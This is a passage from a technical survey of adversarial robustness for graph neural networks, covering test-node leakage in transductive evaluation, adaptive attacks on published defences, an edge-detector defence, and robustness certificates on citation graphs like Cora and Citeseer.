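In the transductive setting, the second sum includes all the test nodes. Its targets are the first model's predictions on the clean graph, which are the same answers f̃ would store. The objective therefore rewards the second model for repeating those answers whatever the attacker does.

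If the model saw the test nodes during training, low training loss nearly guarantees a good test score. Suppose the pseudo-labels are right for 82% of the test nodes, and the second model's predictions differ from them on at most 1% of those nodes for any graph in B(G). Its robust accuracy is then at least 81%. This calculation doesn't apply to nodes the model has never processed.

The leak affects most of the graph. In their transductive experiments, Gosch and colleagues used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 per class for validation, which left about nine tenths of Cora's nodes for testing.

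### The re-analysis of the 2019 result

Gosch and colleagues investigated where the gains reported by Xu and colleagues came from. They trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. Adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from self-training, and adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust than normal training did. They call this last result surprising and don't explain it. The pattern was similar with other architectures, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer. They show these comparisons as curves and don't state what share of the gain each method contributed.

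Xu and colleagues don't mention self-training when they describe their defence, and they refer to predicted labels only in their attack experiments. But their training objective sums the loss over all the nodes in the graph, and only 140 of Cora's nodes had labels for training, so the other nodes' labels must have come from another source. This fits the account by Gosch and colleagues, though that account is still the main evidence that the original defence used self-training.

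Self-training can also help without leakage, even on new nodes, because it gives the model many more examples to learn from. When Gosch and colleagues repeated the comparison inductively on Citeseer, where no test node had a pseudo-label, self-training alone still raised a GCN's accuracy under LR-BCD by 9.2 points at a budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges. Adding adversarial training brought the gain to 10.9 points. The transductive experiments therefore show that adversarial training contributed little to the gains, but they can't separate the effect of leaked answers from the benefit of more training data.

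### Perfect robustness in practice

The GCN in these experiments still lost accuracy under attack, so the leak had not made it perfectly robust. Gosch and colleagues suspected that the architecture was too rigid to take full advantage, and tried a more flexible one. GPRGNN, a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance, computes

$$f(G)=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k}H\Big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

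Here H is the output of a small neural network that processes each node's features separately, Â is the averaging matrix from the GCN, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Multiplying by Â k times brings in information from up to k links away. In these experiments K is 10, and training sets the weights γ₀ to γ₁₀. If γ₀ = 1 and the other weights are zero, the model classifies each node using only its own features. A GCN can't do this, since every layer averages over neighbours in proportions fixed by their degrees.

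They trained GPRGNN with self-training and a PGD budget of 100% of the edges, then attacked it with budgets up to that size. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the full budget.

| Attack, with a budget of 100% of the edges | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 82.0 | 81.8 | 71.8 |
| PGD | 81.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| PR-BCD | 81.4 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| GR-BCD, the greedy variant | 80.7 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
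| FGSM, which greedily flips one edge at a time | 80.6 | 80.9 | 71.0 |
| DICE, which deletes edges within classes and adds them between classes | – | 81.8 | 71.9 |

A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy rapidly as the budget grew.

With a budget of 100%, an attacker could delete every edge in the graph. A model can withstand that only if it classifies nodes correctly from their features alone, so GPRGNN's near-perfect robustness at this budget means that it had learned to classify nodes almost without using edges. The greedy attacks still lowered its accuracy on Cora by up to 1.4 points. They would not have affected a model that used only features, so GPRGNN must still have given a little weight to neighbouring nodes.

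The pseudo-labels explain how a model using little more than features can reach 82% on a benchmark where neighbours are supposed to matter. The first model used the clean edges to predict a label for every node, and GPRGNN then memorised which features went with which label. An attacker who changes only edges leaves the features intact, so GPRGNN can still recognise every test node.

The five-paper chain shows the same effect. A model that ignores edges and multiplies each paper's count of "gene" by 0.9 classifies all five papers correctly in all 1,024 graphs that five nodes can form. Paper 1 contains each term once, so its words don't favour neuroscience. The factor 0.9 works because the developer already knew the answer from the clean graph. When the sixth paper, a genetics paper, is added and linked to paper 5, this model misclassifies it, scoring it 1.0 for neuroscience and 0.9 for genetics.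 The original model classifies it correctly because it uses the link.

A better architecture made the flaw in the test easier to see. When researchers trained GCNs, which can't switch off the graph's edges, the scores stayed well below perfect and the problem looked difficult.

### Earlier work in the same setting

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for graphs, all of which used the transductive setting. Deng and colleagues (2019) and Feng and colleagues (2019) defended against changes to features. Xu and colleagues (2019, 2020) and Chen and colleagues (2021) defended against changes to edges, while Jin and Zhang (2019) and Li and colleagues (2022) defended against both. Guo and colleagues (2022) defended against changes to edges and considered poisoning as well as evasion. Zheng and colleagues (2021), in work on added nodes, and Scholten and colleagues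 (2022), in work on certificates, had already noticed that a model might benefit from remembering the training data.

This list doesn't prove that all eight papers reported illusory gains, because the four-way comparison covered only edge attacks and the 2019 training method. Memorisation also works against feature attacks, since the stored copy includes the features. But GPRGNN's approach is less useful there, because a model that recognises nodes by their features is vulnerable when the attacker changes those features. Each of the other results would need its own inductive test to show how much of the gain remains.

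### Graphs that really are fixed

Some graphs are fixed and fully known. For example, a publisher may want subject labels for a closed archive that will receive no new papers. A transductive test seems to match this situation exactly, and its result is true of the nodes the publisher cares about.

But in that case the publisher doesn't need a robust model. It can classify the archive once, while the graph is clean, and store the labels. Even for arXiv, they would take only about 170 kilobytes at one byte per paper. An attacker who later alters the graph can't change the stored labels, because nobody has to run the model again.

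If the publisher does have to run the model again, the old answers must no longer suffice, usually because the graph has changed. The model should then take genuine changes into account and resist any malicious ones, which is the inductive problem. Gosch and colleagues similarly write that robustness to evasion matters most where the data can also change naturally. Alternatively, the publisher may suspect that someone tampered with the archive before training. No clean copy exists in that case, but the attack is poisoning, which an evasion test doesn't measure. Fixed graphs do exist, but the objection doesn't give a good reason to test evasion defences on them.

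### Recent work

The transductive setting is still used. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, a large 2026 comparison of attacks and defences, uses 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, all in one graph. For each target node, it alters the graph and records both an evasion result and a poisoning result.

The two propositions apply to the evasion results. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so a model that stored a copy of the graph would have a misclassification rate of 0% against every attack at every budget. This doesn't cast doubt on the benchmark's high error rates. On Cora, a single flip by the strongest attack made an ordinary GCN misclassify 32% of the target nodes, even though the GCN had trained on the clean version of the same graph. The low error rates of defended models are harder to interpret,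 because they could partly reflect what those models retained from training.

Poisoning is different because the developer retrains on the altered graph and has no clean copy for the model to memorize, so any pseudo-labels would also come from the altered graph. The benchmark does choose settings such as the learning rate and number of layers on unaltered data, but these contain far less information than a label for every node.

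Comparing a defence's results under evasion and poisoning roughly indicates whether memory helped. GNNGuard, a defence that removes suspicious edges, misclassified an average of 5.0% of test nodes under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning with a budget of one flip, on the three graphs whose edges mostly join nodes of the same class. A defence that relied heavily on the clean graph should have done much worse without it. The gap is larger for RUNG, which changes how a model combines information from neighbouring nodes. On Squirrel, a graph whose edges mostly join different classes, RUNG misclassified 0.3% to 2.7% of test nodes under evasion and 6.3% to 20.5% under poisoning, depending on the attack. Memory may explain this gap, but retraining alone can also change predictions for nodes that the tester picked because the first model got them right. An inductive evasion test would help to show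 whether memory is responsible.

Work from 2025 shows that researchers know of the problem but deal with it differently. *AuditVotes* (2025), a certified defence, keeps validation and test nodes out of the training graph to avoid the transductive pitfall. *EvA* (2025), an attack based on evolutionary search, runs its main tests inductively and reports transductive results on Cora-ML only as a supplement. It outperformed earlier attacks in both settings, as one would expect if the setting matters less for comparing attacks on the same models than for judging defences.

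*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) acknowledges the flaw in the transductive setting but still uses it, and presents its graph results only as a comparison between certification methods. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and it uses labelled calibration nodes to determine how large the set must be. In the transductive setting, the defender computes these nodes' scores on the clean graph, before any attack. If the test nodes arrive later, their malicious links can also change the calibration scores, because information passes along edges in both directions. The defender then has to allow for attacks on both calibration and prediction.

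## Testing with attacks built for the defended model

A tester can allow exactly the changes that the developer trained on and still try very few of them. This often happens because the tester computes the attack on a different model. A transferred attack applies a perturbation found on one model, usually an undefended GCN, to the defended one. An adaptive attack searches for a perturbation using the defended model itself and accounts for how its defence works.

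The five-paper chain shows the difference. Let B_eval contain the true graph and all ten graphs with one edge added or removed. The flips that harm the original model are adding 1–5, adding 3–5 and removing 1–2. The adjusted model, which multiplies every genetics score by 0.72, classifies all five papers correctly after any of these flips, so its robust accuracy under a transferred attack is 100%. An attacker who searches with the adjusted model finds that removing the link between papers 4 and 5 makes it misclassify paper 4, which lowers robust accuracy to 80%. The transferred attack misses this flip, despite having the same set and budget, because it uses only flips that harm the original model.

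Like any attack, both kinds give only an upper bound on robustness. The adaptive bound is usually but not always closer to the true value, so a careful tester runs both and keeps the lower score.

### Seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how much it matters to build attacks for the defended model. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They also retuned the defences to be as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy, because many did poorly with their original settings.

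Attacks on the whole test set had a budget of up to 15% of all edges, which is 760 flips on their main graph (2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges). They call this graph Cora-ML, but other papers call this version Cora, and it is smaller than the Cora-ML that Gosch and colleagues used. Attacks on single nodes had a budget of up to twice the node's degree, with 120 targets in each data split, chosen to cover degrees from 1 to 25. The ordinary attacks used for comparison were perturbations transferred from an undefended GCN.

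For attacks on the whole test set, they summarised each model's results in one number, the relative area under the curve, or RAUC:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db .$$

Here c(b) is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack found with budget b, and a_MLP is the accuracy of a simple network that ignores edges. The integral stops at b₀, where the two accuracies are equal, because ignoring the graph would be more accurate at larger budgets. They scale the result so that the simple network scores 0 and a model with 100% accuracy at every budget scores 1. For single nodes, they use the plain area under the curve.

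Adaptive attacks lowered these areas by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Suppose the simple network has 60% accuracy and a defended model averages 75% over some range of budgets. A 40% smaller area over the same range means the defended model averages 69%, a loss of 6 points rather than 40. Still, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN when each model faced the strongest attack against it.

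Individual defences differ widely from the average. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran most of the same defences on the altered graphs published by Mujkanovic and colleagues, and reported the results in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*. The table gives the RAUC values for evasion attacks on Cora. It omits the seventh defence, ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph during training and would have to be retrained on every altered graph.

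| Model | How it defends | Attack built for the undefended GCN | Attack built for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no defence | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| RGCN | represents nodes as distributions and gives less weight to uncertain ones | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Jaccard-GCN | removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GNNGuard | reduces or removes the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | 0.46 | 0.37 |
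| GRAND | trains on randomly masked features | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | gives less weight to neighbours with unusual features | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| SVD-GCN | replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Building the attack for the defended model lowered the score by 5% to 20% for five of the six defences and by 94% for SVD-GCN. Every attack built for another model left SVD-GCN's score between 0.30 and 0.35, so even using all the transferred attacks in this collection would not have revealed the problem.

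Different defences also have different weak points. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adding edges to high-degree nodes was particularly effective against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. They conclude that there is probably no single perturbation that defeats every defence.

### What an adaptive test involves

The tester generally starts by identifying which part of the model provides the defence. The next step is to try attacks that need little compute, including transferred attacks and ones that need no gradient, before running a gradient attack on the whole defended model. If a component blocks the gradient or makes it unstable, the tester may replace that component with a smoother approximation while searching for an attack, but the final score must come from the intact defence. The tester also has to choose a suitable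 attack loss, tune the attack's settings, and report the worst result at each budget.

The replacement matters for SVD-GCN because an unmodified gradient attack performs badly on it. The model's approximation filters out many of the edges that an ordinary attack adds, and small changes to the graph make its gradients erratic. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a substitute with steadier gradients in the search and reduced accuracy to below 24% with a budget of 2% of the edges. They took three days to get a first working attack on SVD-GCN and half an hour to get one on Jaccard-GCN.

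Older papers often don't make clear whether a test was adaptive. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, if a defence paper mentions only PGD, the attack was almost certainly run on an undefended GCN and then transferred to the defence. Geisler and colleagues are an exception, as they ran their attacks directly on their own Soft Median defence, but the later attacks lowered the estimate of its robustness further.

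The published graphs can serve as a quick first test. If any of them removes a new defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case, and nobody needs to design a new attack to show it. Passing is much weaker evidence. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if it had been the new defence and the collection had lacked the graphs built to attack it.

### The missing category

None of the seven defences uses adversarial training. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded it for three reasons, the first two of which concern poisoning. First, adversarial training assumes that the graph it starts from is clean. If the attacker has already altered that graph, training the model to tolerate further changes may reinforce the attack. Second, an adaptive poisoning attack would take a great deal of computation, since the attacker would have to work through every inner attack in the training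 run. Third, adversarial training against edge changes seemed an unsolved problem, whose reported gains came from separate tricks such as self-training. They wrote that the subject needed a paper of its own, and Gosch and colleagues later took it up.

The 40% figure therefore doesn't apply to adversarially trained models. Their gap under evasion may be smaller, because adversarial training changes a model's weights and adds no filter for an attacker to get around, so an ordinary gradient attack on the trained model is already adaptive in the main sense. Gosch and colleagues test with attacks of this kind, since their attacker has full knowledge of the model.

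But these test attacks use the same kind of gradient as the inner attack, and training may have made that gradient less informative without removing the model's weak points. A gradient-free search would be a useful check. Mujkanovic and colleagues' most effective attack on single nodes was a search that tries every possible flip at the target or its direct neighbours, keeps the most harmful, and repeats. For a node with four neighbours in a graph of 2,485 nodes, a budget of five flips takes about 62,000 evaluations of the model. This is practical for a sample of nodes but not inside a training loop.

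### A detector trained on attack-made edges

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training on edges can train a model on wrong labels, because it keeps a node's original label even when the attack has changed which label is right. This is the over-robustness problem again, and the argument is sound for any set that contains graphs with such changes. It doesn't establish how often these changes occur in training or how much they reduce accuracy, and Li and colleagues didn't include an adversarially trained model in their comparisons. They accept that limits on each node or edge could solve the problem, and Gosch and colleagues took that approach with local budgets.

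Their alternative, GOOD-AT, uses attacks to train a detector instead of the classifier. They train a GCN on the clean graph, attack it with PGD, and label the edges that the attack added as malicious and the original edges as normal. They then train the detector, a small network, to distinguish the two using the features of an edge's endpoints and the GCN's outputs for them. They repeat this with up to 20 separate attacks. At test time, GOOD-AT removes an edge if any of the detectors flags it, and the GCN classifies the nodes in the remaining graph.

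On the published graphs for Cora, GOOD-AT had an RAUC of 0.54 to 0.58 under evasion, close to the 0.61 of a GCN that lost no accuracy. It did less well on Citeseer, where it scored 0.10 under the attack built for the undefended GCN, compared with 0.09 for three of the older defences. None of these graphs came from an attack on GOOD-AT, so Li and colleagues also designed two adaptive versions of PGD. One runs the usual search but, when it draws the final graph, discards any edge the detectors would flag. The other adds the detectors' output to the attack loss as a penalty. The table gives accuracy on Cora in percent.

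| Model and attack | 3% budget | 6% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary PGD | 78.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 66.4 |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 84.3 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| GOOD-AT, PGD with a detector penalty | 82.9 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 78.6 |
| GOOD-AT, PGD that discards flagged edges | 82.6 | 81.1 | 79.4 | 77.5 | 76.5 |

At the largest budget, the stronger adaptive attack lowered GOOD-AT's accuracy by about five points more than ordinary PGD did, but GOOD-AT was still ten points ahead of the undefended GCN. By interpolation, ordinary PGD needs a budget of only about 4.6% to bring the GCN down to 76.5%, so the attacker needed roughly three times as many flips to get past the detectors and reach the same accuracy.

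However, it is uncertain how much the adaptive attack lowers the score. Elsewhere in the paper, GOOD-AT with 20 detectors scores 76.8% under PGD at a budget of 15%, almost five points below the figure in the table. That gap, between two results for what appears to be the same ordinary attack, is nearly as large as the gap between the ordinary and adaptive scores.

Li and colleagues hypothesize a trade-off in which edges that do more damage are also easier to detect, but their tests only partly support it. The attack that discards flagged edges uses the detectors only in its last step, after the gradient search has spent effort on edges that the attack can't use. A search limited to undetected edges from the start might find more harmful ones.

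### Does the detector have a threat model?

GOOD-AT depends on the attack that supplied its training examples, although Li and colleagues present it as a defence that doesn't depend on any chosen property of malicious edges. Its detectors learn what PGD adds when it attacks one particular GCN, at one budget and with one loss, which amounts to an unstated threat model. Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned about defences that study the edges from a single attack and then filter out similar ones. GOOD-AT learns its filter automatically and probably captures more than a hand-written rule would, but it still learns from only one kind of example.

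The training set, B_train, is thus better described as a handful of graphs PGD produced than as every graph within the budget. Unlike the inner attack in adversarial training, the attacks used to train GOOD-AT's detectors target a GCN without detectors, so none of them is designed to avoid detection. Training new detectors on the adversarial edges that earlier ones missed, and repeating this several times, would bring the method closer to the min-max formula.

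In other tests in the paper, accuracy at a budget of 15% was 82.0% under PR-BCD and 83.2% under its greedy variant GR-BCD, about the same as under PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that different attacks produce similar edges. That is plausible for these three, which all follow the gradient of the same kind of loss, but it may not hold for attacks that work differently. If an attacker only deletes edges, for example, the detectors have no false edges to remove, and they can't restore the true ones.

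An inductive test, in which the test nodes were absent during training, gives stronger evidence. Under PGD with a 10% budget, GOOD-AT had 76.0% accuracy on Cora, compared with 59.3% for the GCN and 70.3% for Jaccard-GCN. The detectors had therefore not simply memorised the clean edges of the test nodes. The test used ordinary PGD, so it doesn't show how well GOOD-AT handles adaptive attacks on new nodes.

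### When knowing the defence made little difference

By contrast, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* seems to show that building an attack for the defended model makes little difference. It compared seven attacks using 453,461 training runs, more than three quarters of them spent on choosing settings for the models. Its attackers are grey-box and use a fixed substitute model. The benchmark also ran PR-BCD directly on the defended models, and reports only marginal differences from the version that used the substitute.

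Two choices that testers often treat as details had much larger effects in the benchmark. One is which nodes to attack. Many papers follow Nettack's procedure, which picks nodes the model classifies very confidently, nodes it barely classifies correctly, and some at random. The benchmark added the nodes with the most and fewest neighbours. The attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of the high-degree nodes, so attacks look more effective on a sample with few such nodes.

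The budget explains part of this. The benchmark allows one to five flips per target whatever its degree, and five false edges affect a node with 100 neighbours less than a node with three. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget in proportion to degree for this reason, and found that the number of flips needed to misclassify a node usually grows with its degree. High-degree nodes may therefore not be hard to attack when the budget is a fixed percentage of their degree.

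The other choice is whether to tune the model before attacking it. On Cora and Citeseer, tuning a network called GIN raised its misclassification rate under one poisoning attack by an average of 15 points. On PubMed, tuning another network, GraphSAGE, lowered the rate under Nettack by up to 18 points. These shifts are as large as many of the gains claimed for defences. A fair comparison of an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one therefore requires tuning both with equal care.

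The small effect of adaptivity is compatible with the earlier 40%, because the two papers use the term "adaptive attack" differently. The benchmark runs a generic algorithm on the defended model and explicitly excludes purpose-built attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues redesigned their attacks for each defence. For GNNGuard, they had to ensure that the edges its filter removes still received a gradient. A generic attack that gets no useful gradient from a defence may do no better than a transferred one.

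The choice of defences also matters, because SVD-GCN, which had by far the largest gap on Cora, isn't in the benchmark, and the others had modest gaps even with purpose-built attacks. The benchmark's attacks also target one node at a time, while the 40% average includes attacks on the whole test set. This difference can't be the full explanation, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that ordinary attacks overstated robustness for single nodes as well.

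Another result from the benchmark suggests that its transferred attacks missed much of the defended models' vulnerability. A naive attack that picks edges using only node degrees and features, without gradients or a substitute model, caused the most misclassification in 19 of 45 evasion settings against defended models. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* treats this as a reason to doubt the progress in attack design. The same result would also be expected if elaborate attacks optimised against an undefended model lose much of their advantage when the model changes. Settling the question would require running purpose-built attacks on the benchmark's tuned defences and target nodes.

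### Attackers who don't know the model

The benchmark restricts its attackers because real ones rarely have access to the trained model, and Mujkanovic and colleagues also accept that transferred attacks are relevant to security. An adaptive test might lead a bank to reject a defence that would have stopped every attacker the bank would face. A tester can therefore reasonably choose an attacker who knows little about the model.

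The score then depends on which model the attacker uses as a substitute. In the benchmark, PR-BCD used a GCN as its substitute and did very well when the victim was also a GCN, but it lost its lead over a simpler gradient attack when the victim had a different architecture. A model may therefore seem robust only because the tester picked an unsuitable substitute. A transferred test should name the substitute, and trying several and reporting the worst result is more informative.

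An attacker may also know the defence without having the trained weights, since researchers usually publish their methods and often their code. Such an attacker can train a copy of the defended model on similar data, compute an attack on the copy, and use it against the real model. Transferring an attack from an undefended GCN doesn't cover this case, and giving the attacker the real weights assumes too much. For adversarial training, the test would compute the attack on a second model trained separately with the same B_train, then apply it to the real model. If it did nearly as much damage as an attack computed on the real model, keeping the weights secret would offer little protection.

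## Certificates as a test with a stated set

A certificate proves that no graph in a stated set changes the prediction for a given node. The share of certified nodes is therefore a lower bound on the share of robust nodes, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

### Two bounds on one set

Suppose an attacker leaves the citations of the five-paper chain unchanged and adds or deletes up to three words in total, at most one per paper. The attacker can choose different changes for each paper it targets. A paper's margin is the score of its correct field minus the score of the other field. In the original model, a word influences a paper's scores with a weight of at most ½, so three changes lower its margin by at most 1.5. Only paper 5 has a larger margin, 2.32. This quick bound certifies paper 5, so robust accuracy is at least 20%.

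Suppose an attack finds only that adding "gene" to papers 1 and 2 makes the model misclassify paper 1. Robust accuracy is then at most 80%. The true value is 60%, because changing papers 2, 3 and 4 together also flips the prediction for paper 3. A more careful certificate that used the actual weights would also certify papers 2 and 4, raising the lower bound to 60%. The margin of paper 4, for instance, is 1.22 and can fall by at most 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 1.07, so its prediction cannot flip.

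If the certificate had covered only one word change, it would have certified all five papers, since every margin is above ½. The lower bound would then be 100% and the upper bound 80%, both correct but for different sets. If the certificate's set contains the attack's set, the lower bound can't exceed the upper bound. Part of the gap between them then comes from the difference in sets, and no better attack or proof can close that part.

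Most certificates also treat each node separately, so they overestimate the damage an attacker can do when limited to one altered graph for the whole test set. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) therefore also derives a collective certificate for the entire graph.

### Certified training for features

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first certificates for graph neural networks. Their attacker flips binary word features, at most Q in total and at most q at any one node, while the edges stay fixed. They set q to 1% of the number of features, which is about 28 words on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. Their main results use Q = 12, so the per-node limit q restricts the attacker only on PubMed.

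With a hidden layer, the effects of the changes no longer simply add up, because the network sets negative values to zero. The certificate replaces this step with a looser one. It first computes the range each hidden value can take under the permitted changes. If the range is −1 to 3, an input of 1 should give an output of 1, but the certificate allows any output from 1 to 1.5. This turns the search for the worst margin into a linear program, whose minimum can't be higher than the true worst margin. If this minimum is positive against every other class, the node is robust. A quick approximate solution also gives a valid bound and takes about as much computation as running the network once per class.

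The same calculation suggests harmful word changes, which Zügner and Günnemann try on the real network. If the prediction changes, they have proved that the node is not robust. The lower and upper bounds on the share of robust nodes then refer to the same set of allowed changes. For an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML at Q = 12, they certified 54% of the nodes and broke about a quarter, so the true robust share is between 54% and roughly 75%. On Citeseer it is between 17% and about a third.

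For training, let m_t(k) be the certified lower bound on the margin of node t over class k. The loss is

$$\sum_{t\ \text{labelled}}\Big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(t)+\sum_{k\ne y_t}\max\big(0,\,M_1-m_t(k)\big)\Big]\;+\sum_{t\ \text{unlabelled}}\ \sum_{k\ne \hat y_t}\max\big(0,\,M_2-m_t(k)\big),$$

where ℓ_CE is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean graph and ŷ_t is the model's current prediction. The other terms, called the robust hinge loss, penalise a node until its worst-case margin reaches M₁ = ln 9 or M₂ = ln 1.5. These correspond to worst-case probabilities of 90% and 60%. The target is lower for unlabelled nodes because their predicted labels may be wrong.

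A weak inner attack underestimates the worst-case loss during training. Training on the certified bound avoids this because the true worst-case loss never exceeds the bound.

| Graph | Certified at Q = 12, ordinary training | Robust loss on labelled nodes only | Robust loss on all nodes | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary training and robust loss on all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 54% | 76% | 67%, 68% |
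| Cora-ML | 54% | 74% | 91% | 83%, 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 62% | 63% | 86%, 86% |

A certified prediction can still be wrong. On Citeseer, the model trained on all nodes correctly classifies 99% of the labelled tenth of nodes and 68% of the rest, or about 71% overall. Since 76% of nodes have certificates, some certified predictions must be wrong. The share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified must lie between 47% and 71%.

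The experiments are also transductive. When the robust loss covers all nodes, training raises the worst-case margins of the same nodes that the test then certifies. The certificates are valid for those nodes, but they don't show how many new nodes would be certified. The column for models with the robust loss on labelled nodes only is probably a better guide, though those models were also trained on the full graph.

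Zügner and Günnemann also trained three models on Cora with different values of Q and certified each one over a range of budgets. When the models were certified at any of the three training budgets, the one trained for that budget had the most certified nodes, as expected from the argument for matching. A larger training budget lowered test accuracy only slightly. On Citeseer, raising Q from 12 to 48 reduced it from 68% to 66%, although training accuracy fell from 99% to 87%.

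### Certified training for edges

Changing an edge also changes the weights with which information spreads, so edges need a different certificate. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) provides one for models based on personalised PageRank. In these models, a small neural network first scores each node from its own features. The final score of node t is a weighted average of all the nodes' scores, where each node's weight is how often it is visited by a random walk that starts at t and keeps returning there. An attacker who changes edges can change these weights but not the scores being averaged.

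The set of allowed attacks distinguishes fixed edges, which the attacker can't change, from fragile edges, which it may flip on or off within a local budget for each node and a global budget for the whole graph. With local budgets alone, the problem can be solved exactly and quickly. The algorithm starts from any choice of flips, computes how much reward a random walker would collect starting from each node, picks the most damaging permitted flips at every node, and repeats until nothing changes. The best flips are the same whichever node the attacker targets, so one altered graph per pair of classes is enough to test every node. The upper and lower bounds on robustness are equal, so any node without a certificate is provably vulnerable.

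Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann use a relaxation. It gives only a lower bound on the margin, which again leaves a gap between the bound and the true margin.

They train with a similar hinge loss, using the exact worst-case margin. Each update holds the worst graph fixed and adjusts the network, much as in adversarial training, except that the inner search always finds the worst graph. In the experiment, the attacker could only remove edges. At each node it could remove up to one fewer than the node's degree, and it could not remove edges from a spanning tree that kept the graph connected. Training raised the share of certified nodes by around 13%, and the gain was largest at the budget used in training. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.70 to 0.73.

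Both methods depend on the architecture. The feature certificate needs a network built like a GCN, with fixed averaging weights, and the edge certificate needs PageRank. GPRGNN learns its own weights for each distance, so neither applies to it directly.

### Randomised smoothing

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoid this restriction by treating the model as a black box. They create many noisy copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability p₋ and adding each absent edge with probability p₊. The base model classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier and doesn't cover the base model on its own. The set is

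$$\mathcal B_{r_a,r_d}(G)=\{\text{graphs with at most } r_a \text{ edges added and at most } r_d \text{ deleted}\},$$

with no local budget.

If p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 and the attacker adds one edge, the worst case is that every vote for the predicted class comes from noisy copies without that edge. Such copies make up 99% of the total before the attack and 60% after it. A vote share of p then falls to 0.6p/0.99, which is still a majority if p is above 82.5%. By an extension of the same argument, the required share is 99.0% for three additions and 95.9% for five deletions. The tester estimates p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

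The noise has to be strong enough to hide the attacker's changes but weak enough to leave a usable graph. Bojchevski and colleagues warn that flipping pairs with probability 0.01 on Cora-ML would give each node about 28 random edges, when the average degree is 6. In an experiment that altered both edges and features, they added edges with probability 0.00002. At that value, with p₋ still at 0.6, certifying a prediction against three added edges would require 99.998% of the votes, and even a unanimous vote from 100,000 samples would not establish a share that high with 95% confidence. They found that added edges were the hardest changes to certify against and concluded that none of the models they tested was really robust, especially to changes in edges.

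They also trained the base model on noisy graphs, so that it would still classify them correctly. They left adversarial training for later work, because they had no suitable attack for discrete data.

### Certifying adversarially trained models

Gosch and colleagues applied smoothing to their adversarially trained models, with p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01, 100,000 samples and a 5% significance level. The table shows certified accuracy, the percentage of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified, for Citeseer in the inductive setting.

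| Base model | No changes | 3 edges added | 5 edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, trained with LR-BCD | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Soft Median defence | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, trained with LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, trained with PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

For three added edges, replacing the GCN with GPRGNN accounts for 42 points of the gain, and training accounts for another 25 to 27. The adversarially trained models also used self-training, so the gain from training isn't all due to adversarial training.

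The certified set matches neither training set. The PR-BCD set contains every graph with three added edges, but also graphs with far more changes, including deletions. The LR-BCD set leaves out some of the certified graphs, because its half-degree rule stops a paper with one neighbour from gaining any edges, whereas the certificate lets the attacker add three false ones. The certificate also allows three added edges against each node separately, while the training attack spreads its budget over all the nodes, at roughly one flip for every three nodes.

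Pairing these certificates with the same models' accuracy under attack would therefore be a mistake. The two refer to different sets and different classifiers, since the attack targets the base model and the certificate covers the smoothed one. For example, GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD has a certified accuracy of 69.1% for three added edges and an accuracy of 70.1% under LR-BCD at ε = 25%, but these numbers are not lower and upper bounds on the same accuracy. The certificates do support the claim that the benefit of adversarial training carried over to a set and a classifier that it hadn't been designed for.

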